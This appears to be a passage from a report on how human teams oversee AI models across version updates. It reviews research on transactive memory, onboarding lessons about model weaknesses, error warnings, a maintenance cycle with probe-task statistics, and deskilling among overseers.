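Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, studied groups doing an assembly task, some of which had one member replaced. According to a later summary by two of the researchers, Lewis and Herndon, these groups tended to keep using their old division of knowledge, and their performance suffered. Kush (2016), in *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems*, adds that they expected the newcomer to fill the departed member's role and did worse than groups made up entirely of new members. Like the team that still checks type B, they would have done better without their old directory.

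The harm was easy to prevent. When the researchers coached groups with a new member to pause and reflect on what the group knew, those groups did better than groups that had kept all their members.

Replacing everyone may be less disruptive than replacing one person. In *The Effects of Manipulating Salience of Expertise and Membership Change* (Baumann, 2001), groups did seven rounds of a memory task. After the fourth round, some groups broke up and their members formed entirely new ones. The new groups' transactive memory did not break down, and by some measures it improved. Baumann thinks this was most likely because people brought a useful strategy with them. But an earlier experiment by Moreland, Argote and Krishnan, which Kush cites, found that people lost the benefits of a transactive memory system when they moved to other groups. People can probably reuse a general method, such as dividing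 topics by expertise, more easily than what they know about particular colleagues.

In Kush's own experiment, replacing a group member did no overall harm to transactive memory or performance, contrary to Kush's expectations. Sixty-eight groups of three built an electrical circuit from 30 parts. Some groups had trained together, which usually produces a stronger transactive memory system, while members of the other groups had trained individually. In half of the groups, a newcomer who had trained alone then replaced a randomly chosen member.

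Groups with a newcomer and a weak transactive memory system made fewer errors when someone took on a different role. Groups that had kept all their members made more errors when roles changed if the system was weak, and fewer if it was very strong. Kush only asked people afterwards whether their role had changed, so something else about these groups could explain the differences.

Kush also noticed that groups with a newcomer began by asking one another, and the newcomer, how the practice round had gone, while groups that had stayed together typically didn't. This conversation may have had the same effect as the prompt to reflect in Lewis and colleagues' study, but Kush proposed this explanation after the fact and did not test it.

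In another of Kush's experiments, with Argote and Aven, 109 groups of four worked together by text message. In some groups everyone could write to everyone, and in others all messages went through one person. The open groups did better when membership was stable, but the centralised groups did better after a newcomer replaced a member. The centralised groups communicated more over each available channel, and Kush suggests that a newcomer could easily see how they organised their work.

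### An update doesn't look like a newcomer

Lewis and colleagues' groups made the same basic mistake as the team checking type B. Both kept a division of work that had once been right, though only part of what they knew had become false. Everyone in those groups knew that a member had left, but people may not notice that a model has been updated, because it can keep its name, interface and writing style. Cacioli cites a study by Chen and others in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, with no change of name.

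The lawyers would also know roughly what they had lost with Weber. After a model update, they have no list of what was lost unless the developer supplies one. They could ask a new colleague about his or her knowledge of German leases and get a fairly good answer, but they would need to check a model's account of its own abilities. A pause to reflect would therefore probably help them less than it helped Lewis and colleagues' groups. Until they have checked some of the new version's work, they can reflect only on the old version. But they may be able to keep the old version running for a while, which they couldn't do with a colleague who has left.

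People are poor at noticing silent changes. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify faces in photographs from the American Civil War using one of two facial recognition models. Each person did eight searches, and the model could change between searches without notice. The newer model was much better at ranking correct matches first. It also returned about 20 results per search, while the older one returned 378.

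After each search after the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as before. They were right 48.87% of the time, about what guessing would give. They said the model was different in 57% of the cases where it had changed and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't. Seeing the number of results for both searches did not help them. Nearly every search was for a different photograph, so participants may have confused differences between the photographs with differences between the models.

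They did trust the newer model somewhat more. Without knowing which model was which, they rated the newer one's accuracy at 34 on average and the older one's at 18, on a scale from −100 to 100. But they did not get much more out of the better model. They found 63% of the available matches with it and 56% with the older one, and they made false identifications about as often with both. An overseer needs more than a general sense that today's results are good to know what to check.

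Telling people about a change has limited benefit. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a photo-identification website for two weeks after it added the newer model. The users knew that a "new model" was available and could switch between the two, but nobody told them how the models differed. Each user investigated ten photographs. Of the 100 photographs, they preferred the new model for 54, the old one for 27, and using both for 19.

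Without details of the change, users made up their own explanations. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one considered more features. One suspected that the new model could read writing on the photographs. Another thought the old one was slower, though both took the same time. An update notice without details could likewise leave each member of an oversight team with a different map of the new version.

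People also tend to assume that updates help. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 participants correct the moves of a simple game-playing agent. The experimenters then replaced the agent with another version that fitted the corrections. Most participants compared the two versions and chose which to keep. The instructions for the comparison warned that an update could make the agent worse.

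When the new version was worse on average, participants who saw both versions play on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0% of the time. Participants who saw them play on a board where the two versions' scores differed most chose the better one 72.7% of the time. Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to a belief that feedback always helps. The choice of board may also explain part of it, because an update can help on one board and hurt on most others. It was also somewhat reasonable to assume that updates help, since 65% of updates improved average performance in a group that received every update automatically.

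Solomon and colleagues also cite work by Pareek and others as evidence that merely announcing an update can help restore trust after failures. If so, an announcement could restore trust even when the update fixed nothing, or fixed type B and broke type C.

### Writing a model off for an old failure

The opposite mistake is to underrate a model because an earlier version failed. In the example, the update raised type B's reliability from 70% to 97%. Suppose the team had been doing type B items by hand because the old version was so unreliable on them. At 20 minutes each, 200 items take about 67 hours. That work avoided 60 errors before the update, but now it avoids only six. Whether this is worse than missing the errors in type C depends on how the value of the team's time compares with the harm from an error. For routine internal summaries, the wasted time could easily matter more.

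*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) examines this trade-off with a mathematical model of a worker who can use an AI. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time but the worker believes the rate is 60%, the worker does more by hand. This can keep the worker from handing over too much, but it can also mean forgoing gains from the AI. The result follows from the mathematical model's assumptions, so it shows how underrating an AI could matter but doesn't measure how often it happens.

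*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) associates underestimation of AI with fields where it is fairly new and practitioners are still sceptical. But frequent users can hold on to old impressions too. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a frequent user who thought an agent's proposed actions would be helpful but, because of past experience, doubted that it could carry them out. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, five confident errors in a row by the AI led people to bet less on the remaining 45 questions, even though its accuracy had returned to normal.

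Neither case involved a model that people knew had improved, and there is little direct evidence about that situation. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Solomon and colleagues. When the new version of the agent was an improvement, participants who saw a comparison on the board they had corrected failed to choose the better version for that board about 10% of the time. Among those who saw the board with the biggest difference, the figure was 22%. People sometimes turn down good updates, though in this experiment they accepted bad ones more often.

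Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) carried their expectations of an AI from one task to the next instead of starting afresh. According to the paper, this could lead people to trust weak abilities too much or leave good ones unused. The study covered changes of task, not of version, but people have even less reason to start afresh when a new version keeps the same name.

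The updating rule for beliefs suggests a remedy for both mistakes, which is to lower S, the number of observations an old belief is worth, when the model changes. Suppose Shah has checked 200 type B items and believes the model is 70% reliable on them. He then checks 200 from the new version and finds 194 correct. If the old checks count in full, his new belief is (200 × 0.7 + 194) / 400, or about 84%, which is far too low. If he treats the old belief as worth only ten observations, the result is about 96%.

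The same discount would help with type C. If Shah checked ten items there and found two wrong, the old belief of 98% would fall only to 97% with an S of 200, but to 89% with an S of 10. How far to cut S after an update is a matter of judgment, but ignoring the old evidence altogether would be wasteful when 96% of the previously correct items are still correct, as in the example.

A discount doesn't help, though, if nobody looks at the model's work. A team accepts outputs unchecked on tasks where it overrates the model, and stops using the model for tasks where it underrates it badly enough. If Weber summarises every German lease by hand because an old version did it badly, the lawyers could go through several updates without learning that the model can now do it. They could check by giving the new version a few leases that Weber has already summarised and comparing the two sets of summaries.

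## Can overseers be taught where a model fails?

Suppose Weber compares the new version's summaries with the old ones and finds that the new version handles ordinary German leases well but overlooks handwritten amendments. Shah and Novak could discover this one mistake at a time, or Weber could teach them. This kind of teaching can work when people are learning about one another. Moreland and Myaskovsky gave groups of strangers a written ranking of one another's skills, and the groups built better radios.

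*Onboarding* is researchers' term for teaching people about an AI before they use it. It can correct what people believe about a model without changing which outputs they accept, and it can change which outputs they accept without making the finished work more accurate. Beliefs, acceptance decisions and accuracy therefore each need their own measurement.

### Teaching with selected examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, started from a simple theory of how people learn about an AI. A learner begins with a habit, such as using the AI whenever a question looks hard. After seeing some examples of the AI's work, the learner treats each new case like the examples it resembles:

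decision on a new case = weighted vote of the taught examples close to it, or the old habit if none are close

An algorithm searches cases with known answers for the example that would most improve this imaginary learner's decisions, adds it to the lessons, and repeats. It also sets how widely the learner should generalise from each example. If the range is too narrow, the lesson will rarely apply, and if it is too wide, the lesson will often be wrong.

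If a learner follows the theory exactly and generalises cautiously, the chosen examples bring at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement that the best set of the same size would. In a simulation with photographs, four examples raised the learner's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, compared with the 97.9% that perfect decisions about when to use the AI would have given.

Human participants go through four steps with each example. They first answer a question or hand it to the AI. They then see the correct answer, the AI's answer, and which choice would have been better. Next, they see two similar cases from either side of the region's edge, along with words typical of the region. Finally, they write a rule in their own words, such as "AI is bad at soccer".

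To test this, the researchers had online workers answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty workers studied nine examples and wrote rules for where the AI was right or wrong. They then answered 15 new questions without feedback, with their rules still on the screen. Only 25 wrote the right rules. Of the rest, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature (such as "AI is good at people" when it was good only at musicians), and 11 wrote something irrelevant.

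The taught workers averaged 58.2 and an untaught group 57.6 on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit. The untaught workers had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Among the taught workers, those with accurate rules scored 62.8 and those with inaccurate ones 53.5.

The details suggest that teaching can fail even when the lesson is learned. If workers with accurate rules had followed them, they would have handed over only questions that the AI got right, and would have scored close to 100 on those. They scored 53.4, not clearly better than the 46.7 expected from handing over questions at random. Most of their advantage over workers with inaccurate rules came from questions they answered themselves, where they scored 73.9 against 60.6. They may simply have been more careful readers, which would also have helped them spot the pattern. Mozannar and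 colleagues noticed that these workers often didn't follow their rules.

### Writing the rules for the learner

Since half the workers couldn't describe the regions, a later project supplied the descriptions. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, first recorded how people did a task alone and when they chose to use an AI's answer. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases where people would do better by changing that habit, either by using the AI more or by ignoring it more. For each region,

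gain = errors under the old habit − errors under the new rule

The algorithm keeps a region only if the gain is large enough, the region is neither tiny nor huge, and the same advice suits most of the cases in it.

A language model then describes the region, using examples from inside and outside it. The first description is often too vague. For a set of pictures of empty highways at night, the model began with "the highway during the night" in various weather, but left out that there were no cars. The algorithm then searches for the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and the model revises its description using both. When given a busy city street at night as the outside case, the model added that the highway was uncongested.

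Learners start with a card that gives the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on a few types of case. Then, for each region, they practise on one case, find out whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule while looking through more cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tried this on two tasks. In the first, about 50 people in each group looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. In the second, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Everyone who worked with the AI saw the card, but only some received the lessons. Some also saw the relevant rule on screen whenever a case fell into one of the regions.

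| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with rules on the screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Rules on the screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. People who had taken them also used the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% for those who had not. But another group, which practised on examples with feedback and saw no written rules, reached 80.4% accuracy. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson could be due to chance, so practice may explain part of the gain.

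On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference to accuracy or to how often people used the AI. People shown the rules without the lessons seemed to do worse. Their accuracy was about five points lower, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they took six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the lessons didn't help. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so they seldom gained by overruling it. Its explanations also sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer, so people already had warning of some of its mistakes.

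### Can people recognise the region?

A rule is useful only if the model's errors form a pattern that someone can put into words. This was already a problem in 2021, when Mozannar and colleagues analysed a real question-answering model. They found only a few small regions of error, so they simulated a model instead.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two numbers for deciding whether a region is worth teaching:

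coverage = errors in the region / all errors

error ratio = errors in the region / correct outputs in the region

Before the update, type B in the 1,000-item example had a coverage of 60/70, or 86%, and an error ratio of 60/140, or 0.43. That ratio is just below the cutoff of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used, but they stress that the cutoff should depend on the stakes. In Bansal and colleagues' game, the payoffs made accepting advice worthwhile only above 80% accuracy, so the cutoff would be 20/80, or 0.25.

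They applied these measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one needed. For GPT-3.5, five skills passed the cutoff and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill passed, and it accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned to recognize that weakness perfectly would still not have been taught about almost nine-tenths of GPT-4o's errors. Sorting the problems differently might reveal more, but better models may have fewer weaknesses that are simple enough to teach.

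An algorithm must also find the weaknesses. Stringham and colleagues scored several methods from 1 to 5 on how well their descriptions matched the known weaknesses. Giving GPT-4o all of a model's mistakes and asking what they had in common often scored close to 4, which usually meant an adequate description. The method from the 2023 project never scored above 3.25, and descriptions that score around 3 often leave out something important. People may therefore have practised the wrong rules in the exam-question study, which is another possible explanation for its disappointing result.

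Even so, those rules seem to have taught people something. Stringham and colleagues showed them to 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends. Before and after the lessons, each person judged whether they would use the AI on each of 20 exam questions. Afterward, 18 of the 20 people were better at anticipating where it would fail. This improvement may not show up in final accuracy, because a person who correctly distrusts the AI's answer to an anatomy question may not know the right answer either. Knowing where the AI is likely to fail would still help an overseer who can pass the question to a colleague.

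But this experiment had no untaught group, and everyone saw the same questions twice. People also improved from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the rules, so some of the gain must have come from something other than the rules. They got worse on four subjects. On moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied rules that didn't fit. There were only a few questions on each subject, but players in Bansal and colleagues' game also had trouble telling how far a weakness extended.

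### Warnings that apply everywhere

Telling people that AI makes mistakes is much easier than finding out which mistakes it makes. But a general warning may lead them to distrust its good answers as much as its bad ones.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, found some evidence of this among 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Roughly half spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. The others read only a short general introduction. All the students then solved eight mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was right on four and wrong on four.

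| | Read about limits | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 63% | 81% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 49% | 56% |
| Difference | 14 points | 25 points |

Reading a text about ChatGPT's limits made students significantly less likely to accept its correct advice. Their acceptance of wrong advice fell less, and that drop could easily be chance. If anything, students who had read the text were worse at telling ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones, although the sample is too small to be sure.

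Lower trust can still be useful when mistakes have serious consequences. At the stakes in Bansal and colleagues' game, the students who read about the limits would have lost about 5.3 cents for each pair of one right and one wrong answer, compared with 5.7 for the others. Both groups would have done better to reject every answer, which would have lost them nothing.

A warning may work better when people can do the task themselves. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images of invented tissue samples, which was easy enough to do well unaided. They had advice from an AI that made the same type of mistake throughout. People told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than people told that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same thing. They also repeated fewer of its mistakes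 when they later worked without it. A general warning about AI errors and biases had a similar effect. But in the last of the three experiments, people with both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people without the AI.

Disclosing a specific limitation doesn't necessarily help either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) introduced 418 people in the UK to an AI that looks for skin cancer. One group saw no examples of its work, and three others saw cases where it was confident, cases where it was unsure, or both. A fifth group also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Everyone then rated their trust in the AI, and its likely accuracy, on 15 cases.

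The group that learned about this limitation rated individual cases differently from the group that saw no examples. The groups also differed in how well their ratings matched the AI's performance, but only on some measures of performance. Their trust in the system as a whole did not differ once the researchers adjusted for how inclined people already were to trust AI. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the true diagnoses. They also didn't decide whether to follow the AI, so the experiment can't show an effect on reliance or final accuracy.

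The limitation itself may explain much of this. Knowing that rotating a photograph can change the result gives people reason to doubt the AI in general, but it doesn't help them tell which of 15 photographs it has misjudged.

The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), which studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 as they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information it needed. Two days earlier, 76 of the pupils had attended a two-hour workshop where they learned why language models fail and practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, checking the answer, and trying again.

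Pupils who attended the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete questions unchanged, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. They used complete questions nearly as often as the others did (74.4% and 79.2%). After using an incomplete question, they asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their final answers were modestly better.

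The school's timetable, not chance, determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop also took far longer than reading Puppart and Aru's text. But the pupils had learned to recognise a sign of trouble that they could see before asking anything, and a general warning doesn't give people such a sign.

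Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers, and evidence about professionals is thinner. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models may help physicians more when the physicians are also trained in AI literacy, but comparing separate studies can't isolate the effect of the training. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians leaned towards a language model's advice even when it was wrong. Expertise therefore doesn't remove the need for teaching, but it remains to be tested whether lessons about particular weaknesses would change what physicians do.

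### Practising with a weaker model

Another approach is to let people learn from a model that makes frequent mistakes. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* describes a university course on visual analytics in which 42 students used a small language model that runs on a laptop. The researchers chose it because it was good enough to be useful but wrong often enough that students would have to check it.

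Students worked in one of three randomly assigned groups. The first had to think through each task before consulting the model. The second could consult it at any time but had to evaluate its output against the course materials. The third could use it without restrictions. At the end, the average credibility scores, adjusted for starting scores, were 5.65 for the first group, 6.22 for the second, and 6.60 for the third. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant.

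All three groups used the same weak model, so the experiment shows an effect of the order of work, not of the model's weakness. To test the effect of weakness, the researchers would have needed a group with a stronger model. The scores come from a questionnaire about how much students believed and relied on the AI, so a lower score might mean that students had learned when to check, or just that they thought less of the model. The researchers didn't measure whether students checked more, caught more errors or did better work.

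Students' comments suggest that training on a weak model can also mislead people about stronger ones. Many said that the model's mistakes had taught them to check, as intended. But one reasoned that if a small model could hallucinate so badly, bigger ones must be worse. Bigger models usually hallucinate less. A lawyer who trained on a weak model might likewise learn to check citations, which is useful with any model, but also come to believe that a much better model can't read a German lease.

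### What lessons cost and when they expire

In the 2021 experiment, taught workers spent about 20 minutes on the study and untaught workers about ten. But the traffic-light lessons made people faster afterwards, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. If such lessons added ten minutes and the saving lasted, workers would make up the time after about 325 photographs, even without counting the gain in accuracy.

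The value of lessons for a small team depends on how concentrated the model's errors are. If the three lawyers each spent an hour learning that type B was the weak spot, they would use three hours, enough time to check nine summaries at 20 minutes each. If they then directed 200 checks to type B instead of choosing items at random, they would prevent about 41 more errors in every 1,000 items.

Preparing the lessons is often the larger part of the work. It requires a good supply of cases with known answers that the model hasn't seen in training. The 2023 method also requires records of how people do the task alone and how they already use the AI. A small firm could use something simpler, such as a page of Weber's notes with a few leases to practise on.

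This work applies to one version of one model. On the same school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found one skill worth teaching for GPT-4o, four for Claude 3 Opus, and seven each for the related Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku. After an update like the one that moved the errors from type B to type C, the people who had learned the old lesson best would be most likely to check the wrong items.

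The cases with known answers may still be usable after an update, even though the lessons are not. Weber could run the new version on the same leases and teach only what had changed, as airlines do when pilots move to a new variant of an aircraft. Shah and Novak would still have to give up the old rule, which may be harder than learning it was. Each teaching experiment covered a single version, so none of them tested how well people replace one lesson with another.

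## How should an oversight team divide the work and keep its map current?

Lessons about a model go out of date when the model changes, so somebody has to notice the change, rewrite the lessons and decide what to check in the meantime. A small team can easily fail to assign these tasks to anyone. Researchers have tested parts of this work with AI and other parts only in human teams, and some sensible-sounding proposals remain untested.

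### What overseers need

Recent frameworks largely agree that overseers need the knowledge to recognise a problem, the authority to act on it, and the time and motivation to check carefully. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and others. An effective overseer can intervene, knows enough to see when to intervene, is in a fit state to do so (not exhausted, for example), and wants to do the job well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the organisation has to set aside time for review and say who is responsible for what.

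Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. When Shah corrects a wrong date in a lease summary, that is real-time oversight. When Weber notices that the model keeps missing handwritten amendments and changes how the firm uses it, that is systemic oversight. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, for instance when a partner suspends the model because a client's contract forbids its use. One person can do all three. The map of competence belongs mainly to the systemic layer, which a busy team will probably neglect first because reviewing a single output doesn't require it.

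People assigned to oversee an AI may not end up doing so. Faas and colleagues gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers. Most started re-marking the answers themselves, which they found frustrating and impossible to finish. Afterwards they proposed checking only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worst. They also wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and one said that not knowing these had made it hard to concentrate on overseeing. These were first attempts by people who had hardly ever used AI for grading, but they suggest that overseers without a map tend to redo the work.

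Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that the rules tell overseers what to understand but "say little about whether overseers can realistically meet these requirements". An AI agent can produce plans, commands and documents faster than anyone can read them, and ask for approval so often that the user stops reading the requests. This is a position paper and doesn't test the claim, but a team can apply the objection by calculating its own workload. If Shah receives 60 summaries a day and each takes 20 minutes to check, checking them all would take 20 hours a day, which no amount of training or authority would make workable.

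### A maintenance cycle

Suppose the three lawyers begin by naming regions they can recognise at a glance, such as "German leases, clean scans" and "German leases with handwritten amendments". Each region has an owner, who keeps a written entry with the model version, the date, an estimate of the model's reliability and the number of checks behind that estimate. "98% right, from 200 checks of the March version" is more useful than "good at German" because a colleague can judge how much to discount the figure after an update. The owner should also write down what to do, because Mozannar and colleagues found that people often failed to follow rules they had written themselves.

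While work goes on, the owner checks a random sample of outputs in the region, including ones that look fine. If Weber checked only summaries that looked suspicious, the record would omit mistakes that look plausible.

After a model update, the owners run their probe tasks on the new version. Before anyone sees the results, each lawyer writes down how many errors they expect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar step, which they call pre-commitment, for people about to see an AI's advice. If Weber expects one error in 20 and Shah expects five, Shah may have heard a complaint that never reached Weber. If all three expect one and the model makes four, they learn that their shared belief was wrong, which comparing their predictions would not have revealed. They then meet for 15 minutes to agree on what has changed and what each of them will check. Work returns to its normal pace only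 after this meeting.

| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name regions | Tested with AI | Lessons about named regions helped people find traffic lights, but not answer exam questions |
| Assign owners | Human teams only | Assigned fields helped pairs of strangers remember more, but couples remembered less |
| Record reliability, version and date | Human teams only, without versions or dates | A written ranking of members' skills helped new groups build radios |
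| Sample outputs at random | Untested as a team routine | The statistics are standard, but the effect on overseers' beliefs is unknown |
| Run probe tasks after updates | Untested as a team routine | Researchers compare model versions this way |
| Compare predictions with results | Tested with AI, in part | Feedback made students harder for an unreliable AI to persuade, but they made no written forecasts |
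| Review jointly before resuming | Human teams only | Groups that paused to reflect after a member changed did better than unchanged groups |

None of these experiments tested the whole cycle, and its steps could interfere with one another. For example, an owner who has just written down a prediction may defend it in the meeting.

### How many checks are enough?

The update in the 1,000-item example raised the error rate in type C from 2% to 20% without anyone noticing. Suppose the owner of type C runs 20 probe tasks after every update and raises an alarm if the model gets two or more wrong. If p is the true error rate and the tasks are independent, then

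P(alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^20 − 20p(1 − p)^19

The two subtracted terms are the chances of seeing no errors and exactly one.

| True error rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 6% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 93% |

Twenty tasks would therefore have caught the change in type C about 93% of the time, with false alarms after about 6% of harmless updates. They are much worse at catching a moderate decline. If the error rate more than doubled, to 5%, the alarm would fail to go off about three times in four.

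An alarm also gives only a very rough idea of the error rate. Four errors in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. After an alarm, the owner has to check more of the region, or go back to the old version if it is still available, before recording a new figure.

The threshold has to suit the region. In type B, where the old error rate was 30%, two errors in 20 would be good news, so the owner should look for improvement there. If the owner takes two errors or fewer as a sign that the model has improved, a fall from 30% to 3% will show up about 98% of the time, and an unchanged model will pass by luck only about 4% of the time. The team can then find out with little work that it no longer needs to do type B by hand.

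If each of ten regions has a 6% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update has a 46% chance of setting off at least one. The team can run a second set of 20 different tasks wherever the first set raises an alarm, and act only if the second set raises one too. That cuts the false alarm rate in each region to about 0.4%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a rise from 2% to 20% to 87%.

Small changes are far more expensive to detect. A common approximation for the number of checks needed to notice a rise from p₀ to p₁ is

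n ≈ [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching the change. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the answer is roughly 240. Errors come in whole numbers, so an exact calculation gives slightly more, about 260 checks with an alarm at six errors. At 20 minutes a check, 240 would take 80 hours. Even that assumes the team knows the old rate was exactly 1%. If that figure is itself an estimate from a sample, the team would need about 600 checks of each version.

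Such a rise in type A would add 12 errors per 1,000 items, compared with 36 from the change in type C. A small team can reasonably use its probe tasks to guard against large shifts and accept that it will miss small ones, unless a single error would be very harmful. It can learn more from each task by giving the same tasks to both versions. Differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out, and the owner can read the answers that went from right to wrong.

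### One owner or several?

When a region has one owner, one person sees all the evidence about it. If three lawyers split a region's 20 checks without sharing results, each would see about seven. At a 20% error rate, a person with seven checks has a 42% chance of seeing two or more errors, compared with 93% for a person with all 20. An owner also learns how the model fails, for example that it drops amendments only when they appear in the margin.

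But the team then depends on Weber, who may fall ill, leave or be wrong about German leases. If each region had two owners, each could assume that the other was dealing with a problem. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they used their framework to describe the oversight of an AI hiring system, where two people formally held the role. It is probably better to name one owner and give a deputy a different job, such as rechecking a few of the owner's samples without seeing the owner's verdicts. Nobody has tested this arrangement for maps of AI competence.

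A second check is useful only to the extent that the two people miss different errors. Suppose Weber and Novak each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. But if Novak learned to check German summaries from Weber's notes and misses the same kinds of errors, the share that gets past both could be close to 10%.

Shared records create the same risk on a larger scale. Once Weber writes "amendments: reliable since the June update", Shah and Novak have little reason to check amendments themselves. The lawyers can limit this by storing the checked examples next to the verdict, so that a colleague can see that "reliable" rests on four leases from one landlord. One of Faas and colleagues' groups designed something similar for fun, a "Board of Shame" button for sharing odd student answers with other graders, and one participant said it would be extremely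 motivating. A board of the model's strangest mistakes might keep overseers talking about where it fails, but that use is untested too.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval. A three-person firm can hardly manage this, since the lawyer who needs a summary by five o'clock is often the one checking it. But Novak can check a sample of the summaries that Shah accepted in a hurry. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue, which conflicts with the case for long-term owners. Rotating only the deputies would keep some of the benefits of both.

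### Keeping the ability to check

All of this assumes that owners can still tell a good output from a bad one. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less prepared when they have to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

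The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can point out possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and others (2025) found that after clinics adopted such a system, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, considers this only an early signal because the study compared two periods without a control group. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, that only 19 doctors took part, and that the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly, although it should have if the doctors had lost skill.

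A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but the gain did not clearly last after the AI was removed.

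This is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a moderate decline. Its margin of error includes a fall in the experienced doctors' rate to about 23%. The researchers planned for 688 procedures per phase in each group, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. That number is about right if the starting rate is known exactly, but when both rates are estimates, the usual formula gives nearly 1,400 per phase. Detecting lost skill, like detecting a small change in a model, therefore takes a large sample.

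AI use may harm beginners more, because they can fail to learn a skill at all. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin on 52 programmers new to the work. Those with access to AI ended up worse at reading and debugging code, which are skills they would need to check an AI's programs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better while they had generative AI, but no better, and sometimes worse, when they lost access to it. None of this shows how fast an experienced lawyer who only approves summaries would lose the ability to write one. Even the colonoscopy studies followed doctors who still performed the procedure themselves.

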